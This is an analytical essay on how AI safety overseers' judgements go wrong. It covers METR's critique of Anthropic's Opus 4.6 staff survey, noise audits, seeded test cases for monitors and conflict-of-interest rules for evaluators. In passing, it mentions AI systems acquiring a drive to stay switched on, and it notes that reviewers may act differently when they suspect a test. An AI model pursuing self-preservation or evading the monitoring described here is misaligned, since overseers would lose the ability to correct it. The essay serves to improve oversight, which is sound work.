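METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would have meant that it disagreed with the report's main conclusion, and it raised none. It graded its objection to the selective follow-up as minor. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that the messages had put strong pressure on these five people, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The eleven unchecked answers would be a weakness even if the messages had been neutral.

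METR considered the answer options a more serious problem, which it graded as significant. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. If all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown that nobody believed the model met the threshold, yet a 40% chance is far too high for a company to call the risk very low. Contacting all sixteen people would have fixed this only if the interviewer had also asked for a probability.

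The survey's wording also favoured reassuring answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening described it to staff as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4. The table containing the crucial question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers ruling ASL-4 out, and that the table might lead them to understate the model's abilities. It called these problems and the small number of respondents minor.

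METR also questioned what the survey could show even if staff answered it perfectly. It doubted that people can judge the limits of a model they haven't used much, and it pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing a researcher. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

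In its summary of the review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it considered the survey weak support for that conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

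Anthropic had also limited the consequences of a misleading survey result. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard its policy would require if the threshold had been crossed. That way, its compliance would not depend on the difficult judgement of whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The agreement between the two organisations was another source of unequal scrutiny, because it let Anthropic veto publication of METR's review. A company with that power can block critical reviews and allow favourable ones, leaving readers with a biased selection of honest work. In this case, METR's review was critical and appeared without redactions. Anthropic had also let METR announce during the work that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have noticed if no review had appeared. In future, METR wants companies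 to be able to redact only sensitive details.

Anthropic handled a similar survey differently two months later. It asked 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reports that one of them thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) adds that four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic published these figures but said it suspected they would fall if it discussed the answers further. They might, because some people probably had misread the question. But its experience with Opus 4.6 can't show what would happen if it questioned everyone, because in that case it had talked only to the people who gave the higher answers.

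### When staff overstate what AI does for them

Employees can also err in the other direction. In the Opus 4.6 survey, they estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive. The median was 100%, meaning half thought the model had at least doubled their output.

METR had reason to be wary of such estimates. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. They worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had not done the tasks, were even less accurate, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

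That result came from the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. A newer trial ran into trouble because many developers avoid working without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) concluded that its newer figures were unreliable and probably underestimated the speed-up. A trial will underestimate the speed-up if the people and tasks that gain most from AI drop out.

Self-reports are much easier to collect, but the results depend on what is asked. In a May survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that people said AI made them about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both answers could be right, because people may spend the time they save on less important work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind, which could have made them more accurate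 or more cautious.

Anthropic staff's estimates have since climbed steeply, to a reported speed-up of about four times for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy without any AI if its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author thinks a gain of that size is very unlikely.

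By October, people using Anthropic's best unreleased model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The figure comes from METR's November investigation of the company, which also found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the twelvefold figure came from informal polls on the company's messaging system and that METR treated it as very weak evidence.

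The gap between 12 and 1.9 does not show how much the staff exaggerated, because the two numbers measure different things. The 12 compares a person's output with and without AI, while the 1.9 compares the company's rate of progress with an earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI. Individual gains also translate into smaller gains for the whole company. If AI makes half of someone's work twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, 100 hours of work still takes about 54, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

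Productivity can be measured by counting what people produce instead of asking them how productive they feel. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as they had before. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. In July, METR (2026) published an analysis by one of its researchers that tried to convert the figure into an overall speed-up by treating research as a mixture of coding and other work. In the simplest version of such a model, staff divide their time as before, and the overall gain is the coding gain raised to the power of coding's share of their time. If coding took a third of their time, eight times as much code would double overall output (8^(1/3) = 2). If it took a fifth, overall output would be only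 about 1.5 times as high.

Outsiders cannot safely ignore enthusiastic staff. In an August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe AI was yet doubling the speed of its research, though with less confidence than before, according to Benzinga (2026). After seeing the company's internal data, METR judged that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Evaluators who have shown that people overrate AI's help may become too quick to dismiss later reports that it helps. METR published the finding anyway, which counts in its favour, though Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking the reasoning.

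### What a fair survey would need

A fair version of the Opus 4.6 survey would have taken little more effort than the original. The title and instructions would not mention the decision the survey would inform, and the questions would cover what the model could do as well as what it couldn't. METR recommends letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also recommends surveying more people and describing what access each had to the model and for how long.

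The follow-up should be the same for everyone. An interviewer who doesn't know the first answers could ask all sixteen people what they took "drop-in replacement" to mean, then ask for their estimates again. At fifteen minutes each, the interviews would take four hours. The company would publish both sets of answers and leave any missing answer blank. In a survey of a thousand people, it could interview random samples of those who said yes and those who said no. If three of thirty people interviewed who had said no changed their minds, about a tenth of the others who said no probably would too.

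Questions about productivity need a stated comparison, such as how long last week's work would have taken without AI. Staff could also time themselves on a few randomly chosen tasks with and without AI, so the company can learn how much their estimates tend to be too high or too low.

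## Biases peculiar to one overseer

Two people on the same safety team, with equal salaries and shares, may read the same test results, and one may put the risk at 2% and the other at 7%. Their interests are the same, so something else must explain the gap. If one of them gives the higher estimate for nearly every system they review, that person has an *idiosyncratic bias*, a stable tendency to judge differently from others who see the same evidence.

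An outsider can find a conflict of interest by asking about an overseer's shares, jobs and relatives, but an idiosyncratic bias can exist without any outside stake. So even a complete and accurate register of interests, the list in which officials declare such things, might not reveal it.

An overseer's temperament can bias their judgment of risk, since some people worry more than others. So can their training. A microbiologist who has spent years watching students ruin simple experiments may doubt that written advice from a model would get a novice very far. A security engineer who has seen tiny flaws lead to large break-ins may expect a determined attacker to succeed. Each has learned something true about one field but may apply it too freely in another.

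People also get used to trusting one kind of evidence. A reviewer who relies on benchmark scores and one who relies on an afternoon of using the model will agree as long as both kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. They would probably have disagreed about Claude Opus 4.6, when benchmarks could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold and the decision depended on staff impressions.

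Past public positions are harder to classify. Someone who has warned about AI for ten years may have a stake in being right, but has also repeated the same arguments so often that they come to mind first, even when nobody else will see the judgement. Comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names would give some idea of how much of the bias comes from having a stake rather than from habit.

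The word "bias" here describes a difference from colleagues. It leaves open whether the person or the colleagues are nearer the truth.

### Splitting an error into parts

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) treats a judgement as a measurement that a mind takes, and asks where the error comes from. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the book to cancer radiotherapy and set out its two formulas:

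mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, where each error is the difference between a person's judgement and the truth. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared because each error is the average error plus that person's deviation from it, and the deviations sum to zero.

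In the earlier example of a filter that attackers get past 20% of the time, the evaluators who estimated 8%, 10% and 12% are biased by 10 points and have a mean squared error of about 103. Those who estimated 5%, 20% and 35% have no bias, but their mean squared error is 150. A company that asks only one evaluator should therefore expect a smaller squared error from the biased group, but one that averages all three answers does better with the noisy group.

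Squaring errors treats overestimates and underestimates alike. That may not suit an overseer of AI, because missing a catastrophe could do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

*Level noise* comes from reviewers whose answers run higher or lower than their colleagues' overall. *Pattern noise* comes from reviewers who react unusually to particular cases, such as one who is relaxed about most systems but alarmed by anything to do with biology. Part of pattern noise is *occasion noise*, which comes from temporary conditions like tiredness or time pressure. A reviewer's idiosyncratic bias is their level plus the stable part of their pattern. Occasion noise doesn't count, because it may push the same person the other way next week.

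Wahid and colleagues point out that a psychological quirk can end up in either half of the first formula. A tendency to be too impressed by fluent answers, for example, is a *shared bias* if every reviewer has it, but adds to the noise if only one does.

Kahneman became interested in noise, the variation between people's judgments of the same case, through an insurance company whose underwriters independently priced policies for the same fictional customers. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he recalled being struck most by how little people knew about the noise. Executives had expected the prices to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%. These percentages are the gap between two underwriters' prices divided by the average of the two, so at 55% one price is nearly 1.8 times the other. A customer normally gets one quote from the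 company, just as a model often gets one review from each organisation, so differences like these can go unnoticed for years.

### Three reviewers, three systems

Suppose reviewers A, B and C each estimate, in percent, the risk that three AI systems pose.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Reviewer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Reviewer B | 7 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Reviewer C | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
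| System's mean | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6. The reviewers' means differ from it by −2, +2 and 0, so the level variance, the average of the squared differences, is 8/3, or about 2.67.

The pattern variance measures how far the ratings depart from what they would be if the reviewers differed only in level. B runs 2 points high, so we would expect B to give System 1 a rating of 4 + 2 = 6, but B gave it 7. We would expect B to give System 2 an 8, but B gave it 7. C rated System 1 a point lower than expected and System 2 a point higher. The other five ratings fit exactly. The squares of the four one-point differences add up to 4, and dividing by the nine ratings gives a pattern variance of 4/9, or 0.44.

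The total variance is 3.11. Its square root, about 1.8 percentage points, is the typical distance between a rating and the panel's average for that system. Level differences account for 86% of the variance here, but Kahneman and his co-authors think pattern noise is usually the larger part in real organisations.

Because each reviewer rated each system only once, nobody can tell how much of the 0.44 is occasion noise. B may hold a considered view about System 1 or may have rated it after sleeping badly. If the reviewers rated disguised copies of the same files a month later, half the average squared difference between their first and second ratings would estimate the occasion variance.

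Now suppose the true risks are 8%, 12% and 16%, twice the panel's averages. The table would stay the same, because it contains no true risks. The mean squared error would be 41.8, of which 38.7 is shared bias and 3.1 is noise. Averaging the three reviewers would remove only the noise.

B looked like the group's alarmist but comes closest to these true risks. If the true risks were half the panel's averages, A would come closest. A manager who wanted to drop the outlier would have no way to choose between A and B.

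### How much experts disagree about AI

About half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI comes from which expert is asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. On questions where the experts could give a range, differences between them made up 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%.

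Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, and differences between these groups were rarely statistically significant. Most of the disagreement is therefore within professions, which suggests that broad professional training is not a main source of it. Narrower differences, such as a person's subfield of computer science, could still matter.

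The panel's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, published newer results in June 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 people gave nine months apart to a question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. They included superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. On a ten-level scale, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Stable differences between people would produce this result, but one level is a wide margin, equal to the gap between credit cards and electricity on this scale.

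The Forecasting Research Institute then asked about harm from AI in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. For a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

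Given that fivefold difference, two overseers who put the risk at 2% and 10% may agree entirely about how dangerous a given system would be but disagree about how soon anyone will build it. A panel could check this by asking both for an estimate under each scenario. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one happened, which is a question about governments more than about AI.

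Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think we can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. An overseer with either outlook would probably lean the same way on every question about losing control of AI, which would show up in an audit as level noise.

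The less concerned respondents also knew less about the ideas of AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of it, and familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each side could attribute the other's view to a lack of knowledge.

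Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied. Most of the few safety researchers among them came from the fellowship that supported the survey, so its results are weak evidence about safety researchers elsewhere.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates of the risk as people who didn't. Afterwards, 9 of the 15 who had known a little about it raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Still, the result suggests that an overseer who is new to the subject may pick up the leaning of whoever explains it first.

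These surveys can show how widely experts disagree, but not which of them are right. In 2025, a quarter of the institute's panel gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%.

### Running a noise audit on safety reviews

In a *noise audit*, several people judge the same cases independently, and someone measures how much they differ. Kahneman told Nesterak that the organiser doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the point is to measure variability. A company, a public institute or a group of third-party evaluators could run one on safety reviews like this:

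1. Recruit people who really do such reviews, and ask them not to confer.
2. Prepare about a dozen short files from past reviews, with test results, safeguards and known incidents. Remove the names of the models and developers, and include some cases where the evidence conflicts.
3. Ask for a probability under one written definition of the harm, together with a low and a high bound. A box marked "below 50%", like the one in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, would hide most of the disagreement.
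4. Ask managers beforehand how much they expect the reviewers to differ.
5. Collect everyone's estimates, let the reviewers discuss them, and collect a second set.
6. A month later, slip a few reworded files into each reviewer's ordinary work, to measure occasion noise.

If each file takes an hour, eight reviewers would need 96 hours for the first round. When the risks are small, analysts should compare ratios as well as percentage points, because 1% is ten times 0.1% but less than one percentage point higher.

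Wildlife experts have already used much of this procedure to judge a risk with no past record. The Guam kingfisher, or sihek, is extinct in the wild, and conservationists planned to release captive birds on a Pacific atoll where the species had never lived. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026) gave seven experts the same written evidence and asked them to estimate the danger from seven diseases.

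The average difference between two experts, on the insurance company's measure, ranged from 94% for one disease to 151% for another. When two estimates differ by 151%, one is about seven times the other. The experts then saw each other's answers anonymously, discussed them and revised their own. The noise rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. Ewen and colleagues conclude that the experts probably disagreed about how the diseases would behave, rather than having misread the questions. The seven experts had no formal training in making such estimates, which may have added to the noise.

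The conservationists also considered giving more weight to the better judges, but without data on released birds they couldn't tell who those were. AI panels have the same difficulty with catastrophic risks. The conservationists went ahead with the release, knowing how uncertain the estimates were.

Collecting estimates before the discussion matters even if the discussion changes little. Wahid and colleagues warn that when doctors discuss a cancer case together, one person's mistake can spread to the rest. An audit that collected only the final answers would count the shared mistake as agreement.

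Agreement can have other bad causes. One specialist prepared the evidence for all seven bird experts, as any organiser of an audit has to do, and if that specialist had left something out, all seven might have made the same mistake. Software can also agree too readily, and Ewen and colleagues write that "absence of noise is not absence of error." *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared nine human experts with language models playing the part of experts. The models expressed less uncertainty than the humans and predicted a lower total risk, and the gap between them grew as the tasks got harder.

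An audit also can't show why one reviewer differs from the rest. A person who rates only the biology files highly may be biased or may know more biology. The organiser should ask every reviewer to explain their estimates, because questioning only the outlier would repeat the unequal scrutiny that distorted the Opus 4.6 survey.

### Cases with known answers

To find out who is wrong, an organiser needs some cases where the truth is known, and can mix these *seeded cases* in with the others. One could be an old model, with its name removed, whose abilities later became clear. An engineer could also weaken a filter until it fails a known share of the time, or hide a flaw in a monitoring system and see whether reviewers notice. A seeded case has its answer fixed in advance, unlike the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors, which repeated real measurements. Seeded cases measure how far someone's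 answers lean, whatever the cause, while Thaler's test is designed to detect signs that a person wants a certain answer.

The seeded cases should include both safe and dangerous systems. Suppose there are ten of each. One reviewer flags nine dangerous systems and four safe ones, while another flags six dangerous systems and one safe one. Both are right 15 times out of 20, but the first leans towards alarm and the second towards reassurance. If all the seeded cases were dangerous, the first reviewer would look much better than the second, and so would someone who flagged every system.

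Checking doctors' judgments against known answers has revealed large differences in accuracy. *Noise* reports that the share of cancers radiologists missed on breast scans ranged from 0% to 50%, and the share of healthy women they wrongly flagged ranged from 1% to 64%.

The answers used to test an overseer have to come from something firmer than another person's opinion. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined two benchmarks whose official answers came from people and found enough noise in those answers to change the measured performance of both humans and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

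Like back-checks, seeded cases can't show whether a future system will escape control. Anyone who suspects a file is a test may also review it more carefully than usual.

### Scoring short-term forecasts

Overseers could also forecast near-term events, such as whether anyone will publicly break a new safeguard within 90 days. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 81% scores about 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

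A Brier score measures how wrong a person's forecasts were, but not in which direction. Comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. Suppose an overseer forecasts 40 separate bad events at 30% each, and 20 of them happen. If 30% had been right every time, 20 or more would happen less than 1% of the time, so the overseer has probably been biased towards reassurance. This calculation assumes the events are independent, but events in AI forecasts often aren't, because one unexpectedly capable model can settle a dozen questions the same way.

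The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions on 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated how fast AI would advance. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Comparing the forecasters with each other would not have revealed this shared error.

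The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. So an organiser who finds that someone underestimates one technology shouldn't assume that they underestimate others.

Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk by 2100. An overseer's record can show a bias on questions about the next year or two, and it may justify correcting that person's next short-term forecast, but so far it gives no good reason to prefer one long-term estimate to another. Combining forecasts helped more than picking forecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

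### How many people it takes

An organiser might want to compare groups, for instance to learn whether reviewers who used to work for developers give lower estimates than those who never did. Suppose the true difference is half a standard deviation, which would put the average former employee below about 69% of the others. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

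The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation brings the answer to 64 people per group, or 128 in all. Few AI systems, if any, get close to that many reviewers.

With ten people in each group, the chance of detecting the difference would be below 20%, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence about whether the former employees were biased. Larger differences can be detected with fewer people. The widest gap among the forensic experts whom Murrie and his colleagues hired was 0.85 standard deviations, and about 23 people in each group would be enough to detect a gap that size.

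Studying one person takes many cases instead of many people. An organiser needs about 34 cases to detect an average difference between a reviewer and the panel of half the standard deviation of their case-to-case differences. Reviewing that many hour-long files takes a working week. The same number of full evaluations would take nearly three years at twenty business days each, which some evaluators consider a minimum.

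Testing many people this way will also produce false alarms. If an organiser tests twenty unbiased reviewers at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear biased. Anyone who does should judge a fresh set of cases before a manager acts on the result.

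## Disclosure and recusal rules

Showing that one reviewer's judgements are biased can take dozens of cases, and a safety team may handle only a few a year. Listing the reviewer's shares, past jobs and close relatives takes an afternoon. Most institutions therefore regulate people's interests rather than their judgements, mainly through disclosure, recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods.

### What each rule changes

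An evaluator who left a developer last year might still own some of its shares and have a close friend on its safety team. She might also be due to judge whether the developer's new model has crossed a capability threshold.

| Rule | What she must do | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the shares, the old job and the friendship | What readers know | The interests themselves |
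| Recusal | Stay out of this judgement | Who decides | The biases of whoever replaces her, and anything she says informally |
| Divestment | Sell the shares | How much money she could gain or lose | The friendship, and any hope of going back |
| Cooling-off period | Wait a year or more before judging her old employer | How recent the tie is | The friendship, the shares and habits of thought |

A cooling-off period can also stop an assessor from taking a job with a company she has just assessed. American law on company accounts has a similar rule for some senior jobs. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or head of finance, their old accounting firm generally can't audit that company for about a year. The firm loses a client, so it has a reason to discourage such moves.

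Full divestment can be difficult. A former employee of a private company may own shares that she isn't yet free to sell. Even if she can sell them, she may still own an index fund that holds many technology companies.

Charnock and colleagues add rotation, which replaces evaluators before they grow too familiar with the company. In their view, disclosure makes other sources of bias easier to see and manage.

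### What happens when advisers admit a conflict

Disclosure is the least disruptive option because everyone can keep working. It protects readers only if disclosing a conflict doesn't make people more biased and readers discount those people's judgments by roughly the right amount.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance, then read advice from another student who had examined it closely. The estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators with a conflicted adviser learned about this incentive.

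Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 when their incentive was kept secret and about $24 when they knew the estimator would be told about it. Estimators who were told discounted the advice more, but by less than the extra $4. They made worse guesses and earned less money than estimators who were not told, while their advisers earned more.

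*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports evidence of two ways that disclosing a conflict of interest can distort advice. Advisers may feel free to put their own interests first because they have warned the people they advise. They may also exaggerate because they expect those people to discount what they say.

The estimators also had a difficult job, because they learned that a conflict existed but not how large its effect was. Asking the adviser how much to subtract might not have helped, since the agents in the company-valuation experiment greatly underestimated their own bias.

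Later experiments gave mixed results on whether disclosure makes advice worse. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters stated their result in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose one tended to avoid it, which improved their advice. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice, and no reputation to protect. An AI evaluator can sell shares or turn down a job offer, so disclosure might do more good than the coin experiment suggests.

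The evidence that people discount poorly for disclosed conflicts is stronger. In a trial that Leslie John, Loewenstein and two colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2019, a medical journal showed authors' declared conflicts to some of its peer reviewers but not others. The declarations made no significant difference to how the reviewers, experts whose job was to find weaknesses, rated nearly 1,500 manuscripts. They may have reasonably decided that the methods mattered more than the money, but in that case the declarations gave them little help.

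People can also find it awkward to act on a disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) showed that people who heard of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Someone reading a published report would feel little of this pressure, but board members could feel it when their own safety chief mentions his shares before briefing them.

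The 2011 paper found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. This is a reason to give a board two risk judgements, one from someone without the conflict, instead of one judgement and a declaration of the conflict.

Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how conflicts of interest and working conditions affect AI evaluators. For now, the best response to a disclosed conflict is to check the evidence directly, which outsiders often can't do. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also disclosed that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about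 a job. Readers worried by the job talks could not check the redacted evidence and could only guess how much to discount the conclusion.

### What conflicted experts did at the FDA

Recusal avoids the guesswork, provided that people with conflicts do judge differently. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs and has often let members with conflicts take part.

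Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 of these meetings, held between 2001 and 2004, for a 2006 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*. At least one voting member disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members withdrew. The researchers recounted the votes on particular drugs without the conflicted members. Most margins became less favourable to the drug, but no vote's outcome changed.

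Recounting a panel's votes without the conflicted members can't show how the panel would have voted if they hadn't taken part, because they may have persuaded members whose votes are still counted. Many panels also vote by wide margins, so even a strong bias in a few members would rarely change the result.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied a much larger set of votes, from 379 meetings over 15 years, in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members who sat on the maker's own advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

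Suppose a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way. If ties only to the maker multiply the odds of a favourable vote by 1.5, they raise its chance from 50% to about 60%. If a seat on the maker's advisory board multiplies the odds by five, it raises the chance to about 83%. On a panel of 13 members without ties, the chance of a majority in favour is 50%. It rises to about 57% if three members have ties only to the maker, and to about 72% if those three sit on its advisory board. So conflicts could often decide the result on an evenly split panel and hardly ever on a lopsided one, which is consistent with what Lurie's team found.

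Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may invite doctors who already like their drugs. If so, recusal would remove people with sincere opinions. Those people would still tilt the panel in the companies' favor, but choosing the other members more carefully might be a better remedy.

Pham-Kanter's result suggests paying particular attention to AI evaluators who have ties to a single developer. METR works with several rival developers, so it has less reason to favour one over another. It might still favour the industry, and that bias would be hard to detect by comparing people with ties to one company with people who have ties to its rivals.

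### The rules AI evaluators have written

NPR found in September 2026 that outside evaluators had no uniform set of rules for dealing with a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest. They have begun to write their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

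AEF-1 combines a few prohibitions with disclosure requirements. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist covers specific ones, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

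The standard doesn't cover every kind of overseer. Adan and colleagues found that it fit some public evaluation projects imperfectly because its drafters had in mind third parties testing a developer's systems. They also warn that an item they marked "not documented" may have existed but gone unreported. Readers should treat a blank on a conflict-of-interest checklist the same way.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside developers. It says that developers should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant commercial business with them, and that evaluators should refuse any reward that depends on their findings. Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's tools would probably break the rule on commercial business, although the letter doesn't define "significant".

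The evaluators' own rules differ mainly in how they treat a person who has a conflict. Apollo Research requires recusal for any financial interest in the company under review. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to decide how much money is too much, but it doesn't mention friendships or past jobs. METR says it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. It asks staff to consider how a reader would react to the full details, which covers more kinds of interest and leaves more to their judgement.

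The AI developer Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes firmer rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would be a considerable change from AEF-1, under which an evaluator fills in its own checklist. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would have to follow such rules, so they have an interest both in making the field credible and in having rules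 they can meet.

### Gaps in the checklist

The sharpest criticism of these rules comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who had already co-written a paper on how industry money skews research on technology. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that staff and money move so freely between AI companies, charities and evaluators that the evaluators can't count as independent. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he replied in December with a list of gaps in it.

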